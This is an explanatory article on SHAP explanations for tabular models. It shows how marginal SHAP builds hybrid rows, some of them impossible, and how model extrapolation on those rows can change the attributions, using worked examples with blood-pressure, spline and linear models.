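# Why SHAP explanations can rest on predictions for unrealistic inputs, and how to detect it

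## What SHAP computes

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a method for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. For one prediction, it gives each input a positive or negative number that measures how much the input raised or lowered the prediction relative to the model's average. In its general form, SHAP needs no access to the model's inner workings. It runs the model many times on altered inputs, some of which may be unlike anything in the real data, and compares the outputs.

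### The gap between one prediction and the average

Tabular data has one row per case, such as a patient or a loan applicant, and one column per feature, such as age or income. A prediction model is a function $f$ that takes the feature values in one row and returns a number, such as a price, a risk, or a classifier's score for one class. Training fits $f$ to past rows with known outcomes. The trained function returns a number for any row with the right columns, whether or not such a case could exist.

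SHAP explains a model's output $f(x)$ for one row of data, $x$, called the explained row. It divides the difference between this output and the model's average output over the data, $f(x) - E[f(X)]$, among the features. Here $X$ is a row drawn at random and $E$ is the average over such draws. Each feature's share is its attribution. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, use the example of a model that predicts a person's probability of crashing a car, with the average taken over everyone with a driving licence. Suppose the model predicts 9% for person A and 4% for the average driver. The attributions must then sum to five percentage points, perhaps with +6 for A's accident record and −1 for A's age. These numbers describe the model's output and don't show whether A's age affects A's driving.

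A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so attributions are easy to calculate. Each feature's attribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average value. Other models combine features in ways that no single coefficient captures. For these models, an obvious approach is to hide one feature at a time and measure how much the prediction changes.

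Hiding one feature at a time fails even in simple cases. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give the example of a model that returns 1 if at least one of two yes/no features is 1. For the row (1, 1), the model returns 1, and hiding either feature doesn't change that because the other is still 1. We would wrongly conclude that neither feature affected the result. Hiding features in every possible combination avoids this problem, but we then need a rule to combine the results into one number per feature.

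### Coalitions and the Shapley formula

The rule comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how people who produce something together might split the proceeds. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. The problem is to decide how much of the full team's profit each employee deserves, given the profit for every possible group of employees.

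In SHAP the features take the place of the employees. A coalition $S$ is a set of features kept at the explained row's values while the others count as absent. The value function $v$ gives each coalition a number $v(S)$, roughly the prediction one would expect knowing only the features in $S$. With $N$ for the set of all features and $M$ for how many there are, the attribution of feature $i$ is its Shapley value:

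$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every coalition $S$ that lacks feature $i$, including the empty one, $\varnothing$. The bracketed term is the change in value when $i$ joins the coalition. $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$, and the exclamation marks are factorials ($3! = 3 \times 2 \times 1$).

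The fraction in front is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features are added one by one in a random order. So $\phi_i$ is the average change from adding $i$, over all possible orders. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for adding $i$ to the empty coalition, 1/6 for adding it to each of the two single features, and 1/3 for adding it to the other two together.

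The rule gives a sensible answer on the either-or model. If all four combinations of the two features are equally likely, the average output is 3/4, so $v(\varnothing) = 3/4$. Knowing either feature, or both, makes the output certain, so the other three coalitions have value 1. Whichever feature comes first adds 1/4, and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes first half the time, so its average contribution is 1/8.

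Four axioms single out this formula. No other rule satisfies them all:

- Efficiency: the attributions of all features add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, which in SHAP is the gap $f(x) - E[f(X)]$.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get the same attribution.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the value of a coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if a value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs, and scaling a value function scales its attributions.

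Shapley originally listed three axioms. Sobolev's encyclopedia entry, *Shapley value*, gives the same three, with an efficiency axiom that also covers dummy players.

Efficiency makes SHAP attractive to users because it leaves no part of the difference between $v(\varnothing)$ and $v(N)$ unexplained. It holds because, in any one order of arrival, the value changes in steps from $v(\varnothing)$ to $v(N)$. When the steps are added, the values of the coalitions in between cancel, leaving $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.

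The values of the intermediate coalitions cancel out of the sum of the attributions, but not out of the individual attributions. Attributions of +100 and −98 add up to a gap of 2, as do +1 and +1. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that a feature's contribution to a coalition can be negative and can also exceed the total being divided. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual attributions are reasonable, because errors in the intermediate values don't change the sum.

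### Filling in the absent features

Most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) note in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, so someone has to decide how to define $v(S)$ when some features are absent. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call this often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

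One option is to train a new model for every subset of features, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did in their earliest work. With $M$ features, this takes $2^M$ models, and the results describe all of them rather than only the model that needed explaining. The usual solution is to keep the original model and fill in the absent features with substitute values. There are three common ways to do this.

The simplest method uses a single fixed row, the baseline $b$. Absent features take its values, so $v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$, where $x_S$ holds the explained row's values for the features in $S$ and $b_{\bar S}$ holds the baseline's values for the others. This is exact and takes only one prediction per subset, but the attributions can depend on the choice of baseline. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model of height, weight and gender and a baseline of all zeros. For the same man, gender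 gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0, and −10 if the data code men as 1, even though the two versions of the model make identical predictions. An average row is a less arbitrary baseline, but it can contain values that no person has, such as "half female". Using a baseline also changes the quantity that SHAP divides among the features to $f(x) - f(b)$.

Marginal averaging replaces the one baseline with many. It draws on background data, a set of real rows that usually comes from the training data:

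$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S, b^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

Here $b^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th of $K$ background rows. The model runs once per background row, taking the values of the features in $S$ from the explained row and the rest from the background row, and $v(S)$ is the average output. In each run, the values for the features outside $S$ all come from the same row, so they fit each other, but they may not fit the values of the features in $S$. SHAP with this value function is called marginal SHAP because it fills in the features outside $S$ from their marginal distribution, which is their distribution without regard to the features in $S$. Many papers call it "interventional SHAP".

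The choice of background data also determines which comparison the attributions explain. If the background contains only older men, they explain why the model predicts a higher risk for one older man than for older men on average. If it were the general population, SHAP would probably attribute much of his higher predicted risk to age and sex.

Conditional averaging fills in the absent features with values that are likely given the ones that stay:

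$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

This is the average prediction over rows that match the explained row on every feature in $S$. If $S$ contains a height of 190 cm, the absent weight takes values typical of tall people, whereas marginal averaging would use everyone's weights. This version is called conditional or observational SHAP. It is much harder to calculate because very few rows in any table will exactly match a value such as 5.879 feet, the height Chen and colleagues use as an example, so in practice one has to estimate the conditional distribution.

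Marginal and conditional SHAP both start from $E[f(X)]$ when no feature is present and end at $f(x)$ when all are, so their attributions sum to the same total, $f(x) - E[f(X)]$. If the features are independent, the two methods also agree on every other subset of features, because the distribution of the absent features then doesn't depend on the present ones and both methods compute the same average.

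Marginal and conditional SHAP generally disagree when features are dependent. Janzing and colleagues give a minimal example with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores the second feature. In the data, the second feature is always a copy of the first, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the row (1, 1), the prediction exceeds the average by 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Marginal SHAP gives all of this difference to the first feature, because fixing the second feature alone leaves the average prediction at 1/2. Conditional SHAP gives 1/4 to each feature, because knowing the second feature also reveals the first, and therefore the prediction.

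Researchers disagree about which of these answers is right, and the axioms cannot settle it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) stresses that the axioms apply to the value function, though people tend to read them as statements about the model. In the copied-feature example, the second feature is a dummy in $f$, but under conditional averaging it is not a dummy in $v$, because $v(\{2\}) = 1$ while $v(\varnothing) = 1/2$. The uniqueness theorem establishes one fair division for each value function but does not determine which value function to use.

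### An example by hand

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, use the model $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 4$, with both features uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. This calculation also assumes that the features are independent. The row being explained is $x_1 = 1/2$, $x_2 = 1/3$. Because the model is linear, averaging over an absent feature gives the same result as setting that feature to its mean, which is 0.

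| Coalition | First term | Second term | Constant | Value $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Feature 1 only | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Feature 2 only | 0 | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| Both features | 1 | −1 | 4 | 4 |

With two features there are two orders of arrival, each with weight 1/2:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(5-4) + \tfrac12(4-3) = 1$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12(3-4) + \tfrac12(4-5) = -1$$

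The attributions add up to 0 because the prediction and the average prediction are both 4. They still show that two features had equal and opposite effects. Each feature changes the prediction by the same amount whether it is added first or second, which is typical of additive models and was not true of the either-or model. All three ways of filling in features give the same attributions here, provided that the fixed baseline is the row of means. Marginal and conditional averaging agree because the features are independent, and the row of means gives the same result as a full average because the model is linear.

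Real tables have more columns, and thirty features make over a billion coalitions. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at around ten features when the model has no special structure that simplifies it. Software therefore estimates the Shapley values by sampling. It can draw random orders of arrival, or, as in the widely used Kernel SHAP, draw coalitions and fit a weighted linear regression whose coefficients are the attributions. More samples bring the result closer to the exact Shapley values of the chosen value function, but they don't correct the function itself.

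### Where the method came from

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953. According to Hart's *Shapley Value* (2008), it became one of the central ideas of cooperative game theory, with applications in economics and politics. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used it to explain single predictions. Their 2010 paper showed how to estimate the attributions by sampling, without retraining the model. The method filled in absent features as if every combination of values were equally likely. Their 2013 paper started from the conditional definition, then restricted the method to independent features to keep the sampling manageable.

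Lundberg and Lee gave SHAP its name in 2017. They showed that six existing explanation methods share one additive form and that Shapley values are the only solution of that form with a few desirable properties. They too defined the value function by conditional averaging but computed it by marginal averaging, assuming that features are independent. Kernel SHAP makes the same substitution. This introduces no error when the features are independent, but Aas and colleagues call independent features very rare in observational studies and machine-learning problems.

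## How SHAP builds feature combinations that never occur

Most of the inputs that marginal SHAP gives the model are hybrid rows, which keep the explained row's values for the features in a coalition and take the rest from one background row. Both source rows are usually real, but the hybrid is often a combination of values that doesn't occur in real data.

### Mixing two patients

Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of stroke from age, systolic blood pressure and diastolic blood pressure. Systolic pressure is the highest pressure in the arteries during a heartbeat, and diastolic pressure is the lowest. Patient A is the explained row, and patient B is one of the background rows.

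| Kept from A | Age | Systolic | Diastolic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71 | 168 | 106 | Patient B |
| Age | 34 | 168 | 106 | Rare |
| Systolic | 71 | 102 | 106 | Impossible |
| Diastolic | 71 | 168 | 64 | Unusual |
| Age and systolic | 34 | 102 | 106 | Impossible |
| Age and diastolic | 34 | 168 | 64 | Very rare |
| Systolic and diastolic | 71 | 102 | 64 | Plausible |
| Everything | 34 | 102 | 64 | Patient A |

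Six of the eight rows are hybrids, and in two of those the systolic (highest) pressure is below the diastolic (lowest) pressure. This contradiction comes only from combining A's systolic pressure with B's diastolic pressure, since neither patient's record contains an error.

With 100 background patients, $v(\{\text{systolic}\})$ is an average over 100 rows that all have A's systolic pressure of 102. Every background patient with a diastolic pressure above 102 contributes an impossible row. If we explained B's prediction instead, keeping B's diastolic pressure of 106 would create an impossible row for every background patient with a systolic pressure below 106. So the number of impossible rows depends on whose prediction we explain. SHAP normally returns only the attributions, so a user can't tell which rows went into them.

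### Impossible rows and rare rows

Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, distinguish inputs that are logically impossible, physically impossible, or merely unlikely.

A row is logically impossible when its values contradict each other given what the columns mean, as the blood pressures do. Mase and colleagues also mention people who graduated from high school before they were born, and people who live in both Idaho and Los Angeles County. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank client aged 20 with 25 years of work experience. Anyone who knows what the columns mean can write rules against such contradictions and test every hybrid against them.

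A physically impossible row makes sense as a description but cannot occur in nature. In a table of weather and bicycle rentals, an example is an hour with settled snow and heavy snowfall at 35 °C. Laws and institutions can similarly rule out combinations. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the example of a person under 16 with a driver's licence. Writing rules for these cases requires knowledge of the subject, and it is easy to miss some.

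Other rows could occur but almost never do. For example, a hybrid might combine the youngest age in a table of criminal defendants with the largest number of prior arrests. Such a person is possible, but we would not expect to meet one. These rows are the hardest to identify because a finite table cannot show whether a combination has probability zero or is just too rare to have turned up. Zhao and colleagues' formal definition of an out-of-distribution row covers only rows with probability zero.

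A model may have no training rows near any of these inputs, in which case its predictions for them depend on how it extrapolates. A 34-year-old with very high blood pressure could exist and would have a true stroke risk, even if the model predicts it poorly. But a person's systolic pressure can't be below their diastolic pressure, so there is no correct stroke risk to predict for an input with those values.

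### How much of the calculation uses hybrids

Hybrids make up most of the calculation. Zhao and colleagues prove this with a short argument about the Shapley weights, writing $d$ for the number of features. A coalition $S$ is the starting point for adding any of the $d-|S|$ features outside it, and each addition has the weight given by the Shapley formula. Averaged over all $d$ features, the total weight of $S$ as a starting point is

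$$\frac{d-|S|}{d}\cdot\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}=\frac{1}{d\binom{d}{|S|}}$$

The binomial coefficient $\binom{d-1}{|S|}$ is the number of coalitions of the other $d-1$ features with the same size as $S$. The coalitions of each size together have weight $1/d$, so every size from 0 to $d-1$ is equally likely.

We can see this more quickly by putting the features in a random order and then picking one of them at random. The number of features ahead of it is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $d-1$.

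Only the coalition of size 0 uses unaltered background rows. With 13 features, the other 12 sizes have 12/13 of the weight, about 92%, and all of them use hybrids. The share is the same after the new feature joins, because the sizes then run from 1 to 13 and only size 13 uses the unaltered explained row.

Fewer than 92% of the rows are unrealistic, because some hybrids are ordinary, like the 71-year-old with a blood pressure of 102/64. Others are identical to a real row because the two patients shared the values that SHAP exchanged, which is common in tables with many yes/no columns. On two public datasets, Zhao and colleagues' classifier classified around half of such rows as unrealistic.

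A hybrid can break the relationship between two features only if it takes one from the explained row and the other from the background row. In the patient table, four coalitions split the two blood pressures this way, each with a weight of 1/9, for a total of 4/9. For any pair among $d$ features, the lemma gives a total of $(d+1)/(3d)$, which is 36% with 13 features and approaches one third as $d$ grows. A table with many dependent pairs has many more opportunities for a mismatch, because a hybrid that keeps one pair together will often split another.

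### How dependence makes hybrids unrealistic

Take two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which we standardise so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is $r$. In real rows, the gap between them has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(X_1-X_2)=1+1-2r=2(1-r)$$

In a hybrid that splits the pair, the two values come from different rows. If we draw those rows independently, the values are uncorrelated and the variance of the gap is 2. The gap's standard deviation is therefore $1/\sqrt{1-r}$ times as large in these hybrids as in real rows, or about 4.5 times as large at $r=0.95$.

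The last column below assumes jointly normal features and shows how many of the hybrids that split the pair have a gap of more than three standard deviations, as measured in real rows. Only about 0.3% of real rows have gaps that large.

| Correlation | Typical gap in real rows | Typical gap in split hybrids | Ratio | Split hybrids beyond three real-row standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.3% |
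| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.4 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 1.41 | 2.2 | 18% |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.41 | 4.5 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 1.41 | 10 | 76% |

Correlations this high occur in practice. In the bicycle-rental data that Zhao and colleagues use, temperature and "feeling temperature" have a correlation of 0.99. Moderate correlations are much less of a problem, because at 0.5 a split hybrid looks a lot like a real row on this one pair of features.

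These figures average over all explained rows, and the problem is worse for unusual rows, which are often the ones people want explained. Suppose the correlation is 0.95 and the explained row has $x_1=2$, two standard deviations above the mean. Real rows with that value have an average gap of 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. Hybrids that keep $x_1$ and take $X_2$ from the background have an average gap of 2, with a standard deviation of 1.

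With two features, hybrids that keep $x_1$ lie on a vertical line through the explained row, and hybrids that keep $x_2$ lie on a horizontal line. The two lines form a cross, while strongly correlated data lie in a narrow diagonal band. In Rozenfeld's plot of such a case, part of the cross lies well outside the data. Rozenfeld still defends marginal SHAP and regards this as a practical problem that one can often reduce.

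Pairwise correlation doesn't capture every kind of dependence. Mase and colleagues construct a table with three yes/no features in which every combination occurs except (1, 1, 0). Any two of those values occur together in some row, so checking pairs would not reveal the problem. But if the explained row is (1, 1, 1) and the background row is (0, 0, 0), keeping the first two features and taking the third from the background row produces the missing combination.

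Some other ways to fill in absent features mix values even more. One draws each absent feature separately from its own column, so a single artificial row can contain values from many people. Chen and colleagues suggest that marginal averaging, which keeps each background row's values together, may be more common because it makes a milder assumption.

### Which rows each algorithm uses

The SHAP library offers several algorithms, not all of which use hybrids. The table shows how many rows each one needs to explain a single prediction with 13 features. The counts assume 100 background rows, except in the single-baseline case, and default sample sizes for algorithms that sample.

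| Algorithm | Values for absent features | Model inputs per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Single baseline, exact calculation | One fixed row | 8,192 |
| Kernel SHAP | All background rows | 207,400 |
| Permutation explainer | All background rows | 28,000 |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | All background rows | Equivalent to 819,200 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | None, uses averages within each tree | None |

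Using a single baseline row reduces the number of hybrids but doesn't make them more realistic. All but two of the 8,192 rows mix values from the explained row and the baseline. For larger problems, the Kernel SHAP documentation suggests using a single reference value or summarising the background data with k-means, which replaces each group of similar rows with a representative centre. Like a row of averages, these centres may not match any real row.

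Kernel SHAP samples coalitions and combines each one with every background row. Its regression would give infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, so software can fix their values exactly and sample only from the coalitions in between, all of which produce hybrids. The weights favour very small and very large coalitions. With 13 features, coalitions that keep or leave out just one feature have about 35% of the total weight. Their hybrids differ from a real row in a single value, but that can be enough to make them unrealistic, as when A's systolic pressure replaces B's.

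The permutation explainer starts from the explained row and switches features to background values one at a time, in a random order. Once all the features are switched, it switches them back one at a time. ModelOriented, which publishes explanation software for R, describes this procedure in its package notes. With 13 features, each pass in one direction goes through 12 coalitions that mix values from the explained row and the background. The SHAP version can skip a model run when a feature has the same value in both, which saves time but doesn't remove any unrealistic rows.

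The permutation explainer is SHAP's default for tabular data when the model needs a general-purpose method and has too many features for an exact calculation, according to *Permutation explainer*, a notebook in the library's documentation. If the user supplies a plain table as background data, the explainer uses marginal averaging. SHAP then uses at most 100 of the background rows unless the user raises the limit. Since version 0.52, released in May 2026, the library logs a message when it reduces the background data, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). The notebook also shows an option that switches groups of related features together, which may give more realistic rows. But it groups features by the information they share about the outcome, so it may still separate two values that have to agree.

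TreeSHAP works only for models built from decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether systolic pressure is below 150, and the results lead to a leaf that holds a number. Many models add up the numbers from hundreds of trees. TreeSHAP has two versions, which treat absent features very differently.

Interventional TreeSHAP calculates marginal SHAP values exactly. It follows the explained row and a background row down the tree together. Where they would take different branches, it follows both, using the explained row's branch for coalitions that keep the feature and the background row's branch for the others. Each leaf it reaches gives the tree's prediction for some group of hybrids. The algorithm is fast because it never constructs these hybrids as rows, but its attributions are the same as if it had run the model on all of them. They can therefore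 still depend on predictions for impossible combinations.

The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP uses no background rows. When a tree splits on a feature in the coalition, the algorithm follows the branch the explained row would take. When the feature is absent from the coalition, it follows both branches and averages the leaf values it reaches, weighting each branch by the number of training rows that went down it. Mase and colleagues credit TreeSHAP with using only observed values. Their description matches the path-dependent version, but the claim doesn't hold for the interventional one.

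Even path-dependent TreeSHAP can give weight to feature combinations that cannot occur. Suppose a tree first splits on whether diastolic pressure is above 105, which is true of 20% of the training patients, and then on whether systolic pressure is below 150. If the coalition contains only A's systolic pressure of 102, the algorithm gives a weight of 20% to the leaf for patients with diastolic pressure above 105 and systolic pressure below 150. The real patients in that leaf might have pressures like 145/108, but none can have a systolic pressure of 102, because it would be lower than their diastolic pressure. The leaf's value comes from real patients, but its weight in the average comes from combining A's systolic pressure with a diastolic pressure that A could not have.

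Zhao and colleagues describe the underlying problem as the algorithm only requiring a row to fall on the correct side of each split, whereas conditional SHAP requires the row to match the kept values. In a model with many trees, the algorithm also averages within each tree separately, so the sum of those averages may not be an average of the full model's predictions for any set of real rows.

By default, SHAP's tree explainer uses the interventional version if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise, a detail that users could easily overlook. The library introduced this automatic setting in version 0.47, in March 2025, but supplying data had the same effect before then, as *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) notes. Two analysts can therefore get different attributions for the same prediction of the same model because only one of them supplied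 a background table. For many classifiers, the tree explainer also defaults to explaining log-odds, a transformed version of the probability. Explaining the probability itself requires the interventional version, which uses the hybrid rows.

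## What models predict where they have no data

When SHAP gives a stroke model an impossible patient with a blood pressure of 102/106, the model still returns a risk estimate. That estimate depends on how the fitted function happens to extrapolate from the real patients.

Training picks a function whose predictions come close to the known outcomes on the training rows. Many functions fit these rows about equally well but give very different predictions elsewhere. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) state formally in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* that the data determine the average outcome only for combinations of feature values that can occur. For other combinations we need an extra assumption, for instance that the relationship is linear everywhere. Users rarely choose this assumption themselves, because it comes with the type of model.

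### How different models extrapolate

A linear model continues in a straight line beyond the range of its data. If its predicted risk rises by two percentage points for every 10 units of systolic pressure, it keeps rising at that rate at pressures no living person has.

Interaction terms, which multiply features together, can change predictions much faster. If two features are strongly correlated and standardised so that 0 is average, they are usually both high or both low in real rows, so their product is positive or close to zero. A hybrid with the values 3 and −3 has a product of −9. With a coefficient of 5, the term subtracts 45 from the hybrid's prediction, but adds about 45 for a real row with both values near 3.

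A decision tree can only return the values stored in its leaves. Beyond the outermost split on a feature, the prediction stays the same however far the feature moves. A random forest averages many trees, so its predictions are flat there too. Its leaves hold averages of training outcomes, so it can never predict more than the highest outcome in its training data.

In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much these differences matter. They turned maths problems into small programs and ran each program on about two thousand sets of inputs to produce tables with exact answers. They then trained models on the rows with the lowest 80% of answers and tested them on the rest. The scores below are medians over 100 tables, with 102 training rows each. An $R^2$ of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and a negative $R^2$ means they are worse than always predicting the average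 answer of the test rows.

| Model | Median $R^2$ on the highest answers |
|---|---|
| Random forest | −4.30 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | −4.06 |
| Linear regression | −0.76 |
| TabPFN v2.5 (a pretrained neural network for tables) | 0.76 |
| Polynomial with squares and products | 0.94 |

The polynomial probably did well because it could match many of the arithmetic formulas that generated the answers. It might do badly on a different kind of table. The ranges of the test data matter more for SHAP. In about 82% of the test rows, every main input was within the range seen in training, and only the answer was outside its range. Hybrids are similar in that each value comes from a real row and looks ordinary by itself.

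Random forests cannot predict above the highest outcome in training, but boosted trees can, because they add up the outputs of many trees instead of averaging them. Cheng and colleagues describe all their tree ensembles as having this limit, which is too strong for the boosted ones. Suppose the training rows are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with outcomes 0, 1 and 1. A boosted model whose trees each use a single feature can fit these rows by adding 1 for each feature that equals 1. It then predicts 2 for the missing row (1, 1), twice the highest outcome in training. Hybrids are often missing combinations like this one.

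A random forest's predictions are not always flat in gaps between real rows. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013), which introduced plots that follow one row's prediction as a single feature changes, includes a forest trained on 1,000 simulated rows, none of which had positive values for both features. In that empty quadrant, the forest's predictions still rose roughly in proportion to the square of the first feature, a pattern carried over from neighbouring rows. Local linear forests, a variant that fits a line around each point, extrapolate linearly far from the data, as simulations in *Progression* (2024) show.

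Many neural networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. The function computed by a network of these units is made up of straight pieces joined at bends, and past the last bend it continues in a straight line. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the predictions of very wide two-layer networks approach a straight line along any direction from the origin, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance. In experiments with other networks, predictions often became nearly straight almost as soon as the inputs left the training range.

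Networks with different units can fit the same training data almost equally well and still predict very different values outside its range. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained three small networks on the curve $x^2$ between −3 and 3. All three fitted it almost exactly there. Past 3, a ReLU network that has learned the slope at that point continues at roughly $6x-9$, which gives 27 at $x=6$ instead of 36. The predictions of the network with sigmoid units, whose outputs have an upper and a lower limit, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Those of the third network, which used GELU units, a smooth relative of the ReLU, grew without limit in both directions.

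Networks with very many inputs may behave differently, with predictions that drift towards a constant. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that this often happened as inputs became less like the training data. The constant was close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. Because they tested images and text, their results are weak evidence about tables with a dozen columns. Rocha and colleagues expect networks with few inputs and no limits on their output to diverge instead.

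These rules mostly describe predictions far from the data, but many hybrids lie in gaps between real rows, where dependence between features is also a problem. Xu and colleagues proved that the networks they studied learn a linear relationship correctly everywhere if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. Missing combinations of features break this condition. In their example, camels appear only in deserts in the training photographs, so the photographs don't determine how a network will treat a camel on grass.

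### A spline with two continuations

In a small example, we can follow these differences all the way to the attributions. Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, uses the model

$$f(X_1,X_2)=b_0+b_1X_1+b_{12}X_1X_2$$

where $X_1$ has a standard normal distribution and $X_2$ is 1 exactly when $X_1$ is positive, and 0 otherwise. The correlation between the features is about 0.8. On real rows the model is a linear spline, a line that changes slope at one point. Its slope is $b_1$ to the left of zero and $b_1+b_{12}$ to the right. Rows with a negative $X_1$ and $X_2=1$ cannot exist, and neither can rows with a positive $X_1$ and $X_2=0$.

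Let $b_0=0$, $b_1=1$ and $b_{12}=8$, so the slope is 1 on the left and 9 on the right. For the explained row, $X_1=-3$ and $X_2=0$, the model predicts −3. The average prediction is $8\,E[X_1X_2]=8/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx 3.19$, so the two attributions must sum to −6.19.

Two different models can match this spline on every possible row. One is the formula itself, which a regression with an interaction term would recover. The other is a decision tree that splits first on $X_2$ and then only on $X_1$, with enough leaves to follow the line closely.

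The two models disagree about impossible rows. At $X_1=-3$, $X_2=1$, the formula predicts $-3+8\times(-3)=-27$. The tree sends this row down its $X_2=1$ branch, where every training row had a positive $X_1$. The row therefore ends up in the leaf for the smallest positive values of $X_1$, where the tree predicts about 0.

Marginal SHAP uses these predictions as follows:

| Features kept | Predictions in the average | Formula | Tree |
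|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | All real rows | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| $X_1=-3$ | Half with $X_2=0$, half with $X_2=1$ | −15 | −1.5 |
| $X_2=0$ | All values of $X_1$, positive and negative | 0 | −0.40 |
| Both | The explained row | −3 | −3 |

In the second line, the formula's value is the average of −3 and −27, and the tree's is the average of −3 and 0. In the third, the formula's value is the average of $X_1$ over its distribution, which is 0. The tree's prediction is close to $X_1$ when $X_1$ is negative but stays near 0 when $X_1$ is positive, so its average is $-1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx-0.40$.

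The attributions for the formula are:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(-15-3.19)+\tfrac12(-3-0)\approx-10.60$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12(0-3.19)+\tfrac12(-3+15)\approx+4.40$$

For the tree:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(-1.5-3.19)+\tfrac12(-3+0.40)\approx-3.65$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12(-0.40-3.19)+\tfrac12(-3+1.5)\approx-2.55$$

According to the first explanation, $X_2=0$ raised the prediction by 4.40, but according to the second, it lowered the prediction by 2.55. The SHAP values add up to the same total in both explanations, and the two models make the same prediction for every row that could occur.

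To see where the difference comes from, write $c$ for a model's prediction at the impossible row (−3, 1), and $h$ for its average prediction when $X_2=0$ and $X_1$ takes the positive values found in the data. For any model that matches the spline on real rows, the attributions of this row are

$$\phi_1\approx-3.65+\frac{c-h}{4},\qquad \phi_2\approx-2.55-\frac{c-h}{4}$$

The tree has $c=h=0$. The formula has $c=-27$ and $h\approx0.80$, which moves about 6.95 of attribution from one feature to the other. No real row affects $c$ or $h$, so a model could fit the data perfectly and still give $X_2$ any attribution.

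A third perfect model is a tree that never splits on $X_2$. It can still reproduce the spline because the sign of $X_1$ determines $X_2$. The SHAP value of $X_2$ is then exactly zero, and $X_1$ receives the entire −6.19. Rozenfeld points out that a little randomness in the data could lead to a different tree that performs about as well. The later a tree splits on $X_2$, the smaller that feature's share.

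Rozenfeld also finds the formula's attributions hard to interpret. For every possible row with a negative $X_1$, the coefficient 8 multiplies zero and has no effect on the prediction. Yet it accounts for −6 of $X_1$'s attribution in our row and +6 of $X_2$'s. Both amounts grow in magnitude as $X_1$ moves further from zero, although the meaning of $X_2=0$ stays the same. Rozenfeld proposes taking background rows only from the explained row's own region.

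The formula and the tree disagree less on the other side. For the row (3, 1), $X_2$ gets about +4.40 from the formula and +6.95 from the tree. Someone who compared the two models only on rows like this one might conclude that the choice between them hardly matters.

### Two linear models with the same predictions

The problem can arise even with two linear models. Zhao and colleagues give a simpler case in which one feature is always twice the other, $X_1=2X_2$, as when a table lists the same price in two currencies. The models $10X_1+X_2$ and $X_1+19X_2$ then both equal $21X_2$ on every real row.

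If both features average zero, each marginal SHAP attribution is the coefficient times the feature's value. Both models predict 21 for the row (2, 1), but the attributions are 20 and 1 for the first model and 2 and 19 for the second. They differ because the models disagree on hybrids such as $X_1=2$ and $X_2=-1$, for which the first model predicts 19 and the second predicts −17.

There are infinitely many such models. For any number $a$, the model $aX_1+(21-2a)X_2$ makes the same predictions on real rows, and its attributions for this row are $2a$ and $21-2a$. With $a=100$ they are 200 and −179.

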